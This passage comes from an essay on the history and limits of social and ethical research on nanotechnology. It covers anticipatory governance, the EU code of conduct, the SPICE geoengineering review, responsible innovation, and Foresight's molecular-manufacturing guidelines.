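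Roache also counted philosophers' thought experiments as speculation, and said that the critics' standard would rule out some important ethical work. Nordmann, in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, replied that he did not object to thought experiments, since everyone involved knows that the premise is imaginary. He had made the same point in 2007, when he wrote that philosophers take such scenarios seriously enough to learn from them without believing them.

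Hansson makes a similar distinction in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*. In moral theory, an unrealistic case can test a principle that is meant to hold even in extreme circumstances. In applied ethics, where people want to know what to do, such a case is harder to justify and can distract them from urgent problems.

### Speculation that does not give advice

The philosopher Armin Grunwald tried to keep the speculation while removing what the critics objected to. Under his proposal, scholars must make clear what kind of knowledge, if any, supports a claim about the future, and must not present their reflections on speculative claims as applied ethics. He called this "explorative philosophy".

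An applied ethicist might recommend a privacy law for the machine that reads thoughts. Under Grunwald's scheme, a philosopher would first separate what experiments have established from what promoters have extrapolated or assumed. The philosopher could then ask what the idea reveals about how people now understand minds and privacy. That work is useful even if nobody ever builds the machine, because it is about people in the present.

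This approach avoids foreshortening, since an explorative philosopher never reaches the step that says "so we need to prepare". But it also gives up much of what governments were paying for. Congress had asked for research that would identify concerns and influence laboratory work, which is different from interpreting what people dream about. There is also no sharp boundary between speculative and ordinary uncertainty. Toxicologists did not know what nanotubes would do to factory workers over 30 years, but somebody still had to decide how much exposure to allow. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* proposes a more gradual approach, matching the ethical method to how mature the technology is.

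### Anticipating and predicting

David Guston defended the Arizona centre by saying that it anticipated rather than predicted. He defined anticipatory governance as a capacity, spread widely through society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". Nerlich (2014) quotes this definition in *Anticipation and prediction* and finds the same contrast among financial traders. For some of them, predicting means believing that something will happen, while anticipating means being ready for what might happen and having a plan.

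On this view, a scenario is an exercise. A fire crew that practises for a plane crash learns to work together under pressure, which is useful even if no plane crashes. Similarly, scientists who discuss an invented brain implant might become better at noticing the social side of their own research, whether or not anyone builds the implant.

Nordmann agrees that being prepared is valuable but denies that it requires imagining the future. He cites physics students who had to run across a basketball court and drop a ball so that it landed on a marked spot. They knew the law of inertia, yet many let go too late. More knowledge of the future would not have helped them, because knowing how something will behave is different from being ready to act. He says firefighters and pilots prepare for surprises in the world they already know by training for accidents that have happened before in some form.

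Nordmann thinks present-day scholars are being paternalistic when they judge a world transformed by new technology by their own values, because the people who live in it will have changed along with their machines. Focusing too much on imagined futures can also make people overlook what is happening now. According to him, policy makers who expected the latest science to determine the future of energy failed to notice the rise of fracking, an old idea.

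The fracking example is a fair warning, but the argument about paternalism seems weaker, at least for nanotechnology. Although people's values change, we can safely guess that our descendants will not want to breathe toxic particles or be killed by new weapons. Refusing to think about these risks also affects later generations, because it leaves them with whatever happens. Guston made a similar point in 2013, when he wrote that an "ethical ostrich" who hides from the future may help to perpetuate present injustices.

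Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, concludes that Nordmann's idea of anticipation is too narrow. He distinguishes four approaches to the future, which he calls predictivist, strategic, exploratory and critical-hermeneutic. Scholars who take the last approach ask whether visions of the future are plausible and desirable. Nordmann's objections apply to people who claim to know what is coming, and Urueña sees them as a reason to do more of the critical work, some of which Nordmann himself recommends under other names.

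Guston's distinction is sound in principle but difficult to maintain in practice. Nerlich found that the meanings of "anticipation", "foresight" and "prediction" overlap. Choosing which futures to discuss also takes some judgement about what is likely. Even the Arizona centre's plausibility checks on its fictional scenes were a weak form of prediction. People who hear a scenario may also take it as a forecast, even if it was not meant as one. Nordmann and Rip had warned that social scientists could give this impression when they showed the public dramatic visions of the future to get interesting responses.

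Some of this research would be useful even if the imagined technology never came. Fisher's laboratory visits would still have much of their value, since the researchers had been discussing their own current decisions. The citizens' forum would keep less of its value. Its panellists' preference for treating disease over enhancing healthy people could apply to many technologies, but their opinions of bionic eyes with extreme zoom are of little use if nobody builds such eyes.

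### Borrowed promises and "criti-hype"

Social scientists could hardly avoid relying on other people's forecasts. Philip Shapira and colleagues found in 2010 that the first social scientists to write about nanotechnology cited scientists and visionaries more than they cited one another. Their picture of the technology therefore came largely from people with a reason to promote it. A forecast can gain authority this way without new evidence. If a sociologist repeats a chemist's prediction and an ethicist cites the sociologist, the prediction seems to have support from three fields even though it rests on one chemist's opinion.

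The finding shows that these scholars depended on promoters for information, but not that they believed everything they read. People also cite claims they want to attack, and at first there was little else to cite.

Lee Vinsel, who studies science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, made a harsher accusation in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. He accused some critics of "criti-hype", which means repeating promoters' exaggerated claims but presenting the results as frightening instead of wonderful, and profiting from the excitement. For example, a promoter may say that a device will read minds and make a fortune, and a critic may say that it will read minds and destroy privacy, though neither has shown that it will read minds. The Vice podcast *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, with Vinsel as its guest, applied the term to fears about artificial intelligence.

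Some of the research on nanotechnology fits this description. Officials at the National Science Foundation had promoted the idea that biology, computing and brain science would converge at the nanoscale and allow radical changes to the human body. The foundation then paid for the Arizona centre, which made human enhancement the subject of its citizens' forum. The panellists were free to object, and many did, but the promoters had supplied the subject.

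Most of the other research fits this description much less well. The result of Kahan's experiment would stand even if nanotechnology had never produced anything, and the Dutch workshops and Fisher's students dealt with practical matters such as food packaging and laboratory waste. McCray studied the promises themselves, as did Berube in his 2006 book *Nano-Hype*, and both were exposing exaggeration rather than repeating it.

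Vinsel's point about profit applies much more widely than his point about repetition. Almost everyone in the field benefited from the hype, including those who criticised it, because governments would not have paid for two national centres to study the social effects of an obscure branch of materials science. This gave scholars a reason not to conclude that their subject was unimportant, even if they did not spread the hype themselves. Keiper wrote in 2007 that a recurring theme of the social science on nanotechnology was the importance of social science on nanotechnology.

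In a later essay, which NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises, Vinsel complains that critics deplore the harm technology does but then study the latest fashionable invention, which few people use and which has not yet hurt anyone. His objection applies even to careful work that made no predictions, such as a poll about nanotechnology, if most respondents had barely heard of the subject. A legal study of the silver in Samsung's washing machines would have met his standard fairly well.

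## How did the work turn into responsible innovation, and did that last?

Scholars could stop depending on a single fashionable invention by studying how people develop new technologies in general. Between about 2008 and 2013, several who had worked on nanotechnology did this under the name of responsible innovation, a policy and research programme whose proponents ask innovators to anticipate the effects of their work, reflect on it, include the public, and respond to what they learn. European Union policymakers call it responsible research and innovation, or RRI.

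The move from nanotechnology to responsible innovation worked fairly well for the ideas and for some of the researchers. Responsible innovation has its own journal and appears on British grant application forms, and its methods have spread to synthetic biology and quantum technology. But funding remained a problem. The European Union did not renew its main funding programme for research on science and society when Horizon Europe replaced Horizon 2020 in 2021, and social research has almost disappeared from the US nanotechnology programme's annual report.

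### The code of conduct of 2008

On 7 February 2008 the European Commission recommended a code of conduct for nanotechnology research to the EU's member states. The Commission had unusual influence because it also paid for much of the research. According to Harvard Law School's *European Commission Adopts Nanosciences Code of Conduct* (2008), it was the world's largest single funder of the field, with €1.4 billion spread over 550 projects.

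The European Commission's *A code of conduct for responsible nanosciences and nanotechnologies research* (2009) gives the full text of the code, which begins with seven principles: meaning, sustainability, precaution, inclusiveness, excellence, innovation and accountability. "Meaning" required research to be comprehensible to the public and to serve people's well-being. Few scientists would object to most of these principles, but accountability was much more demanding. Researchers and their organisations were to remain accountable for any social, environmental or health effects of their work on present and future generations, though a chemist can hardly know what somebody will make from a new particle in 50 years.

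The guidelines that followed were more practical. Funders were to ask for a risk assessment with every proposal and to pay for research on ethical, legal and social effects. Funders and researchers were to work with outside participants to consider the future implications of a technology "at the earliest stages", so that they could prepare for harmful uses. The Arizona centre was doing something similar, which it called anticipatory governance.

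The Commission also listed research that people should not do or fund, including work on artificial viruses that might cause disease and enhancement of healthy people that led to addiction or served only to improve performance illicitly. Until long-term safety studies were available, it said, researchers should also avoid deliberately putting nano-objects into the human body, food, toys or cosmetics if people might be exposed to them. Read literally, this rule would have delayed much of nanomedicine, including the cancer treatments that politicians had used to promote the field.

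But the code was voluntary. When ministers from the member states discussed it in September 2008, they invited governments to "take note" of it and observed that the established principles of responsible research applied to nanotechnology anyway. They also wanted the Commission to consider European competitiveness when it revised the code. In a foreword, a Commission director interpreted these conclusions generously, writing that they showed how greatly the member states shared the Commission's commitment.

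The EU then funded a separate project, NANOCODE, to publicize the code and help people apply it. The *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the Commission's research information service, describes a "MasterPlan" for wider use and an assistance tool called the CodeMeter. CORDIS's *Give your opinion on the Nanotech Research Code of Conduct* announced that the Commission was also asking researchers, companies, journalists and campaigners for their opinions of the code. These efforts suggest that laboratories were not adopting it readily.

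### A funding council asks the public

Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds university research, focused on its own funding decisions. In 2008, while preparing to invite proposals on nanotechnology for healthcare, it paid for workshops where members of the public discussed what the money should support. Participants liked technologies that would help prevent illness or detect it early, and that gave people more control over their own health. They were warier of devices that would both diagnose and treat a patient automatically. The council took these views into account when it wrote the call for proposals.

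The American panellists had expressed similar preferences that year, but only the British participants were advising on a decision the council was about to make.

The physicist Richard Jones, who advised the council on nanotechnology, soon doubted whether the field would last as a single enterprise. Jones (2011), in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, called it a "socio-political project" and thought its prominence might already be fading. The older sciences it had brought together still had their own leaders, heroes and stories. On this view, a sociologist of nanotechnology had more reason to look for a broader subject than a chemist, who could stop using the word "nanotechnology" and carry on much as before.

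The EPSRC was already broadening its approach. In 2009 it asked applicants for grants for capturing carbon dioxide with nanotechnology to list the risks their research might create, including social and ethical ones. In 2011 it applied similar thinking to a project that had little to do with nanotechnology.

### The balloon that did not fly

The project, Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE), was about geoengineering, which means deliberately intervening in the climate on a large scale. The researchers wanted to know whether particles released high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. They planned to send up a balloon on a hose about a kilometre long and spray out some water.

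The water was harmless, so an ordinary safety review would have found little wrong with the test. People objected to what the test might lead to. For example, governments might make less effort to cut emissions if they believed they could cool the planet artificially.

The EPSRC made the test depend on the judgement of an independent panel, which met in June 2011 and considered five questions:

1. Had the team identified the risks of the test and made them acceptable?
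2. Did the test comply with the relevant regulations?
3. Had the team explained the nature and purpose of the project clearly?
4. Had it described possible future uses and effects, and arranged to keep reviewing them?
5. Had it arranged to find out what the public and other interested groups thought?

The panel was satisfied on the first two questions but wanted more work on the other three, so the council postponed the test that September. In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, cancelled it. He was concerned about the lack of rules for such experiments and about a possible conflict of interest, because people involved in the project had applied for a patent. Campaigners, including the ETC Group, had also demanded that the test be stopped, so the panel was only one of several influences on the cancellation. The computer modelling and laboratory work continued.

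The SPICE case is stronger evidence that social review can affect research than most of the laboratory cases from nanotechnology. Fisher's visitors left every decision to the scientists, whereas the SPICE panel advised a funder that could withhold permission, and the researchers had to wait. It is less clear that the result was good. A harmless experiment that could have taught the engineers how a long hose behaves in the wind did not take place, because of worries about a much larger one that nobody had proposed to carry out.

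### Four dimensions and where they came from

Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, who had both helped with the SPICE review, used it as the main example in *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013), written with Jack Stilgoe. The paper described responsible innovation as taking care of the future by collectively looking after science and innovation in the present, and gave it four dimensions. The EPSRC adopted a version of these the same year under the initials AREA, for anticipate, reflect, engage and act.

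| Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten | EPSRC | What it asks of researchers and funders | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Anticipate | Consider what might happen, including unintended effects, without claiming to predict it | Arizona's scenarios and the Dutch workshops |
| Reflexivity | Reflect | Examine their own purposes, motives and assumptions | Fisher's conversations in laboratories |
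| Inclusion | Engage | Discuss the work with the public and other affected groups | The EPSRC's healthcare workshops |
| Responsiveness | Act | Change the direction of the work in the light of the other three | The postponement of the SPICE test |

Some of the same people were involved, which partly explains the resemblance to earlier work on nanotechnology. *A Framework for Responsible Innovation*, by Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues, proposed almost the same four dimensions, and its co-authors included Erik Fisher and David Guston from Arizona. Nick Pidgeon, who had compared Californian and Welsh views of nanotechnology, also ran public discussions about SPICE.

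Other parts of responsible innovation had a longer history or came from different fields. The genome programme had established the practice of funding social research alongside science. The dispute over genetically modified crops had persuaded British officials to consult the public early. Manufacturers already reviewed new products in stages, deciding at each stage whether to continue. Geoengineering provided the clearest example of responsiveness, the dimension for which nanotechnology had the weakest evidence.

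The framework's main weakness is vagueness. Owen and colleagues acknowledged that responsible innovation lacked "definition and clarity, both in concept and practice". Several years later, the linguist Brigitte Nerlich was still making this complaint, calling RRI and anticipatory governance "extremely fuzzy and difficult to operationalise" in *Anticipating public reactions to emerging sciences and technologies* (2018). The framework does not specify how many futures researchers should consider when they anticipate, or what finding would justify stopping when they respond. The SPICE panel avoided some of this difficulty because it had five fairly specific questions and a particular experiment to judge.

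### From Horizon 2020 to Horizon Europe

The European Commission announced in 2011 that responsible research and innovation would be central to Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020. REF's *Responsible Innovation*, a case study from Britain's national assessment of university research, says the announcement followed a March meeting of experts that Owen attended. Universities write these case studies to show that their research had influence, so this one may overstate Owen's part. René von Schomberg, a philosopher and Commission official, also advocated responsible innovation and cited the nanotechnology code as an example of how to put it into practice.

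The Commission promoted RRI through six "keys": public engagement, gender equality, science education, open access to publications, ethics, and governance. Several of these were already concerns of its earlier Science in Society programme, which had funded NANOCODE. The British version, by Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, had described a way of making decisions, whereas most of the Commission's keys were separate policy goals. A project could make its papers free to read and appoint more women without discussing whether its product was worth making.

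RRI was supposed to influence all of Horizon 2020, but Science with and for Society, the part of the programme dedicated to RRI and related subjects, had a budget of about €462 million over seven years, or 0.6 per cent of the total. By comparison, the NNI had usually reported a share of 2 to 3 per cent for education and societal dimensions. The comparison is rough because other parts of Horizon 2020 also paid for some social research.

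The wider ambition succeeded only partly. Peter Novitzky and colleagues, who worked on an EU-funded project to promote RRI, reported in *Science* in 2020 that Horizon 2020 had not consistently integrated ethics, open access, public engagement and the other elements of RRI. Because they had an interest in seeing RRI continue, their criticism of its performance is more convincing than their case for strengthening it.

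Horizon Europe, which runs from 2021 to 2027 with a budget of about €95.5 billion, has no direct successor to Science with and for Society. Some of the earlier programme's topics moved to a section on reforming the European research system. The law that established Horizon Europe still mentions responsible research and innovation (RRI) and includes the aim of having citizens help set research agendas, but RRI is no longer one of the programme's main organising ideas.

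Some of the keys did better as separate rules. Researchers with Horizon Europe grants must make their papers freely available, and universities and public bodies need a gender equality plan to be eligible for funding. The Commission still reviews the ethics of proposals. It is much easier for an official to check whether a university has a gender equality plan than whether a laboratory has reflected on its purposes. Toxicology had a similar advantage over social research in the United States.

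In Britain, responsible innovation has survived in the standard grant application. UK Research and Innovation, which now includes the EPSRC, asks applicants about "ethics and responsible research and innovation". Far more scientists have to think about the subject this way than ever met a visiting sociologist, but a written answer is also much easier to produce and then forget.

### New names in Arizona and elsewhere

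American universities and scholarly organisations did more than the federal government to keep the work going. Guston became the first editor of the *Journal of Responsible Innovation*, which began publication in 2014. In 2015, Arizona State University opened its School for the Future of Innovation in Society. Guston was its director, and Fisher also joined. When NSF funding for the nanotechnology centre ended in August 2016, some of the centre's leading members already had positions at the new school.

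A school has more secure funding than a research centre because it can earn money by teaching. But it has much less direct access to laboratories than a centre that agencies created to work alongside them.

Researchers from the US centres and other countries founded the field's learned society, S.NET, as the Society for the Study of Nanoscience and Emerging Technologies. According to Youtie and colleagues, S.NET kept its initials but became the Society for the Studies of New and Emerging Technologies to extend beyond nanoscience. The journal *NanoEthics* kept its title but adopted the subtitle "Studies of New and Emerging Technologies". In 2025 it published *The Risk of Ethicalisation in Ethical Engagement with Quantum Technologies*.

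### Synthetic biology and then quantum technology

Synthetic biology, in which engineers redesign living things or build biological parts for new purposes, was one of the first fields the work moved into. Michael Reinsborough, who helped to assess the Arizona centre's influence, also worked at BrisSynBio, a synthetic biology centre in Bristol. By 2018, Nerlich had listed several similarities between synthetic biology and nanotechnology. Both had venture capital and government support, and promoters of both feared another dispute like the one over genetically modified food. Social scientists could now offer responsible innovation as well as ethics and public engagement. Yet public awareness of synthetic biology was possibly even lower than it had been of nanotechnology, and there was little or no public debate.

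Others turned to artificial intelligence, which Nerlich thought had already caught the public's imagination. Stilgoe, for instance, went on to study self-driving cars. But the most detailed account of what later researchers took from nanotechnology is about quantum technologies. These are sensors, computers and communication systems that directly use quantum effects such as entanglement.

*From Nano to Quantum* (Shelley-Egan and De Jong, 2025) compares the debates about nanotechnology and quantum technology. Clare Shelley-Egan worked on DEEPEN, a European project on the ethics of nanotechnology that ran from 2006 to 2009, and is now at the Dutch Centre for Quantum and Society. Eline De Jong studies how quantum computers affect security. They estimate that quantum technology is at about the stage nanotechnology had reached in the 2000s, and they don't want ethicists to start again from nothing.

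They mainly argue that most of the ethical problems are familiar. Better quantum sensors could increase surveillance, and expensive quantum computers could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, but privacy and inequality are long-standing concerns. They describe quantum technologies as "radical intensifiers", which make existing problems worse without necessarily creating new kinds of problem. Keiper made a similar objection to nanoethics in 2007.

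This argument is sensible, but it weakens its proponents' case for dedicated funding. A new research programme is easier to justify if quantum technology raises unprecedented questions than if the questions are mostly old. Shelley-Egan and De Jong recognise that ethicists therefore have incentives to emphasise novelty. They also accept that a technology can bring real breaks with the past, so the claim that a problem is familiar needs evidence too.

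Shelley-Egan and De Jong think some of the lessons about speculation have not yet been learned. Quantum sensing is closer to practical use than quantum computing, with possible applications in medical imaging, navigation and finding objects underground, but discussion of social effects concentrates on computing. Nordmann and Rip had found that nanoethicists also preferred to discuss remote possibilities. Shelley-Egan and De Jong want ethicists to ask who is making the promises about quantum technology, what evidence supports them, and who would benefit.

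Another inheritance is a habit of pleasant discussions in which nothing is at stake. Researchers on DEEPEN called this the "conversational mode" of responsible development. Scientists, officials and citizens could express their concerns, but the conversation did "not culminate in a decision that will cost some and benefit others". Shelley-Egan and De Jong see a risk of this in "quantum for good", a slogan the board of the Dutch quantum programme has promoted. People can spend a long time discussing which uses are good without asking whether the programme deserves the money. *The Risk of Ethicalisation in Ethical Engagement with Quantum Technologies* also warns that turning everything into an ethical discussion can strip the concerns that prompted it of their substance.

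The same Dutch programme pays for Shelley-Egan's work. She has still criticised its slogan, but this is the kind of dependence that worried Viseu at Cornell. A social scientist paid by a technology's promoters may find it easier to criticise how they talk about the technology than to recommend spending less on it.

The new field is also smaller. Shelley-Egan and De Jong count two national centres for the social study of quantum technologies, one in the Netherlands and the other at Stanford University, and say that quantum technologies have not prompted the burst of activity among social scientists that nanotechnology did. Governments and companies have so far dominated the discussion, which is largely about national and economic competition. In nanotechnology, worries about toxic particles gave governments a reason to bring in outsiders early on. Quantum computers threaten existing encryption,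 but governments can ask cryptographers to deal with that and may see less need for sociologists.

### What remains in the US nanotechnology programme

Some social research continued inside American nanotechnology after the two centres closed. From 2015 to 2025 the NSF funded the National Nanotechnology Coordinated Infrastructure, a network of university facilities where researchers from elsewhere could use expensive equipment. Arizona State, one of the sites, led the network's work on social and ethical issues. This work was mainly training, including a winter school for young scholars and a programme that took science and engineering students to Washington to learn how policy is made.

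In 2026 the NSF invited proposals for a replacement, the National Quantum and Nanotechnology Infrastructure. The National Science and Technology Council expects it to support quantum engineering, semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced manufacturing, but does not mention work on social or ethical issues. This is only weak evidence that the NSF will drop such work, because the Council's report does not describe the old network's social research either. Still, the people who run that research cannot count on a place in the new network.

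The same report still names ethical, legal and social implications as part of the NNI's goal of responsible development, but nearly all of its examples are about physical hazards. Agencies are studying plastic particles in human organs, fumes from 3D printers and smoke from wildfires, often with methods first developed for manufactured nanomaterials. This research is useful, and it shows that toxicologists also found new subjects for their skills. But it does not address who should control a technology or whether people want it.

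The clearest exception is a project funded by the Department of Agriculture on food made with genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Its researchers are weighing benefits against risks, consulting interested groups and developing courses. One of their objectives is to find ways "to ensure acceptance" of these foods, which resembles the House Science Committee's hopes for nanotechnology in 2003.

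## What became of the people who prepared for molecular manufacturing?

Social scientists could take their methods from nanotechnology to other fields, but the much smaller private group that took Drexler's machines seriously had prepared for one technology, which still does not exist. The group wrote safety rules for self-replicating machines, then argued that nobody needed to build them, and never got a government programme of its own. Drexler later worked on artificial intelligence. The Foresight Institute still exists and now also funds AI safety research, while the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology seems to have become inactive.

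### Rules for machines nobody could build

In February 1999, twelve people spent a weekend in Monterey, California, drafting rules for molecular manufacturing. The group included Drexler, Christine Peterson and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle. They modeled the rules on the NIH's 1970s guidelines for recombinant DNA, which many private laboratories followed voluntarily.

The main rule in the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* was that no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural environment. Peterson's unusual fuels and encrypted instructions were two ways to ensure this. Designers could also make a machine depend on signals broadcast from outside, so it would stop copying itself when they stopped, or program it to shut down on a fixed date. Bill Joy, who had just called for scientists to abandon such research, joined a discussion of the draft in May 2000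 and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance.

The group disagreed with Joy that the technology should be given up, arguing that a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave development to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. That is a fair warning about rogue laboratories, but even an imperfect ban might delay them long enough for others to prepare defences. People who would ignore a ban would probably ignore the voluntary guidelines too.

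By 2006 the guidelines had reached a sixth version, with scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments could rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. The original aim was for research sponsors to adopt them, but Jacobstein (2006) admitted in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* that openly discussing long-term risks and possible regulation had made this difficult. Merkle did attach the guidelines to his testimony to Congress in June 1999, and a colleague cited them at a Senate discussion in 2006.

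The comparison with recombinant DNA was also weaker than it looked. Biologists in the 1970s could already do the experiments that worried them, and the NIH could withhold grants from those who broke its rules. In 1999 nobody had a replicator on which to test the Foresight rules, and nobody would have lost a grant for breaking them.

### A factory that could still multiply

Phoenix and Drexler's 2004 paper, "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", made many of these precautions less important. Jacobstein, who used it in revising the guidelines, defines an autonomous replicator as a device that contains both the machinery and the instructions to build another like itself. The tools in Drexler's factory could not build copies of themselves, and Jacobstein compares a tool taken out of the factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket.

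The factory could still make another factory if people supplied the materials and instructions, which is why the paper's title includes the word "exponential". *Developing Molecular Manufacturing* (Phoenix, 2005) explains why the tools would have to be so small. A 2-kilogram microscope that placed ten carbon atoms a second would need about 10²⁵ seconds, or some 300 million billion years, to place its own weight. A tool one-tenth as long in each dimension has a thousandth of the mass and can work about ten times as fast, so it produces its own weight 10,000 times sooner. At 100 nanometres, a millionth of the microscope's size, the tool would need about ten seconds. Phoenix's own totals are ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic slip, but the scaling argument holds.

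Phoenix estimated that a complete factory might build another, even one twice as big, in less than a day. The number of factories could therefore still grow very quickly, and a government could use them to make an enormous number of weapons.

In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that fear of runaway machines had distracted people from more serious questions, including strategic competition.

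### The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology

Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, a business manager, founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in December 2002 to work on such questions. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (2003), they recommended basing the new industry on a fairly large, self-contained factory under central control. Many people could use such factories without being able to make whatever they liked.

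This plan would have required unusual trust between governments. Someone would have had to decide which products to allow, and a rival government would have had a strong reason to build a factory without the restrictions. Governments would have had to negotiate an agreement while most of their scientific advisers doubted that such a factory could exist.

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology also published scenarios to help organisations look for policies that would work in several different futures. Arizona's social scientists used scenarios in a similar way. In the Center's *A Goal Postponed*, researchers keep making progress, but each modest success draws attention away from the original goal. Officials apply the term "molecular manufacturing" to simpler techniques. A small group working on Drexler's version makes slow progress because it lacks money, which it cannot raise without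 faster progress. In 2022 the group announces a complete blueprint, but most people say they won't believe it until they see it.

The Center had said that its scenarios were not predictions. This one was fairly accurate about the lack of money and interest, but much too optimistic about the science. In the story, structures containing billions of precisely placed atoms are almost commonplace by 2018, and the struggling group has built a small piece of diamond atom by atom. Real laboratories were nowhere near this then. Successful substitutes may have drawn some interest away from molecular manufacturing, but the work also proved harder than its supporters had expected.

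### What the National Academies concluded

Supporters had their best chance of official backing in February 2005, when a National Research Council committee held a workshop on feasibility. Phoenix and Jacobstein both gave presentations. Congress had asked only about molecular self-assembly, but the committee decided to also consider the broader question of whether anyone could build complex systems with molecular precision.

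The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) concluded that self-assembly was feasible for making materials and simple devices, which manufacturers were already doing. But simple self-assembly has no way to correct errors, so it becomes less reliable as the number of parts grows. For example, if each joint has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, an object with a million joints will be perfect about 37 per cent of the time. With ten million joints, about one object in 22,000 will be perfect. Complex products would need another method of control, such as the mechanical positioning that Drexler had proposed.

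The National Research Council committee was undecided about Drexler's proposal. Its members accepted that the arguments used established science and did not identify a fatal flaw, but researchers had not demonstrated many of the key ideas in experiments. The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions the proposed systems would eventually carry out, or their error rates, speed and energy efficiency. Researchers might use a computer model to show that a structure would be stable and still not know how to build it.

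The committee compared the proposal with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rockets and with recent studies of space elevators. Rockets reached space within about half a century, but nobody has built a space elevator. The comparison therefore fairly illustrated that calculations alone could not settle the matter.

In 2006, a National Academies report recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the abstract models of molecular manufacturing. It also recommended that they look for early experiments that would be useful in their own right. Foresight took this as encouragement and titled its response *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, but no large programme followed. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) reported that nobody was making a focused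 effort to develop the technology, although scientists were studying related subjects for other reasons.

### Two people and a billion-dollar programme

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, also collected figures on the organisations involved. The table shows these figures beside those for the centre at UC Santa Barbara and the NNI. "Atomically precise manufacturing" is a newer, roughly equivalent name for molecular manufacturing.

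| Organisation | Main subject | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute | Molecular manufacturing and other future technologies | $814,135 in revenue, 2013 |
| Institute for Molecular Manufacturing | Molecular manufacturing | $2,194 in revenue, 2013 |
| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | Effects of molecular manufacturing | Not available; two people in 2007 |
| Center for Nanotechnology in Society, UC Santa Barbara | Social effects of nanotechnology | About $1.1 million a year from the NSF over two five-year awards |
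| National Nanotechnology Initiative | Nanotechnology research | Over $1.5 billion, 2015 |

Foresight's revenue was about three-quarters of the Santa Barbara centre's average award, so the private effort was not negligible compared with the government's social research. But Foresight spent this money on conferences, prizes and work on other subjects. The Santa Barbara centre also had a university's support and could plan five years ahead. Its directors called it "an unparalleled national commitment" to research and education in the Center for Nanotechnology in Society's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2016). The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology said on its website in 2007 that it depended completely on small grants and individual donations.

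The university centres also did little of the private group's work. People familiar with the field told Open Philanthropy that academics working on nanotechnology's ethical and legal issues mostly dealt with nanomaterials. Some scholars of responsible innovation saw the argument between Drexler and Smalley as a warning against focusing on the distant future.

### Did the advocates alienate the scientists?

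In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy suggested that the advocates were partly responsible for their own isolation. He chose his cases partly because they resembled research on AI risk as it stood in 2016. He compared molecular manufacturing with cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. He thought advocates in both fields sought public attention before doing much technical work and were dismissive of the scientists whose help they needed. Chemists resented the attention and worked to exclude the advocates of molecular manufacturing.

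Muehlhauser was "very uncertain" that the hostility had made much difference, and thought doubts about feasibility might explain all of the slow growth. His detailed examples of exclusion come from cryonics rather than nanotechnology.

The dates support only part of Muehlhauser's account. He says George W. Bush created the NNI in 2003, but President Clinton had announced it in 2000. Drexler published a technical paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1981, five years before *Engines of Creation*, so the public campaign did not come first. Muehlhauser can reply that there was still very little experimental work behind the campaign.

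Relations also seem to have been better in the late 1990s than his account suggests. Smith (1998), in *A Policy Framework for Developing a National Nanotechnology Program*, thanked Smalley, Merkle and Peterson together as leaders in molecular nanotechnology, though he noted that Smalley and Merkle disagreed about whether a self-assembler was possible. Smalley and Merkle both praised nanotechnology's prospects at a House hearing in June 1999. The popular book *Engines of Creation* had been in print for 13 years by then, so it alone had not caused a complete break.

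Scientists broke openly with Drexler once the federal programme was under way. This timing better fits McCray's history, in which they distanced themselves from him to protect their funding. It is also compatible with Kaplan and Radin's argument that the press sharpened the dispute.

Muehlhauser and the historians may all be partly right. Years of publicity could have irritated chemists, and large grants could then have given them a stronger reason to act. But if McCray is right, more tact would have helped Drexler less than Muehlhauser's account implies, because the NNI's promoters would still have wanted to keep fears of grey goo from threatening their budget. Drexler's publicity helped interest politicians in nanotechnology, which may have benefited the field while hurting his own part of it.

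### Where they went

Drexler was a visiting academic at Oxford by 2015 and worked at the university's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which he wrote there, argued that very capable AI could consist of many specialised services, each with a limited task, rather than a single agent with long-term goals. He had earlier made a similar change to his nanotechnology proposals when he replaced the assembler with the factory.

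His earlier argument may also have left less technical safety work to do. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that he knew of no technical research agenda for making molecular manufacturing safe comparable to those that existed for AI. He did not think the technology would cause large-scale physical accidents. The main remaining dangers were weapons and arms races, and it was hard to interest governments in these while experts disagreed about whether the factories were possible.

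Foresight broadened its work and now gives grants for AI safety, including computer security and the safe interaction of several AI systems, but it has not abandoned molecular machines. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology is harder to trace. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), Phoenix was still its director of research that summer. Its old papers were still online in 2020, but that is weak evidence that anyone was still working there.

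### Have expectations revived?

Supporters' early forecasts were very confident. Zyvex, which described itself as the first American molecular nanotechnology company, wanted to build an assembler. Zyvex Labs' white paper *Molecular Nanotechnology*, which seems to date from about 2000 with later changes, called the technology "almost certain" to arrive within 20 years. Drexler and Phoenix were more careful when they spoke to Open Philanthropy in 2014 and 2015. They thought a powerful version might be possible within a decade if people invested heavily and agreed on how to develop it. Neither happened, so their forecast was never really tested.

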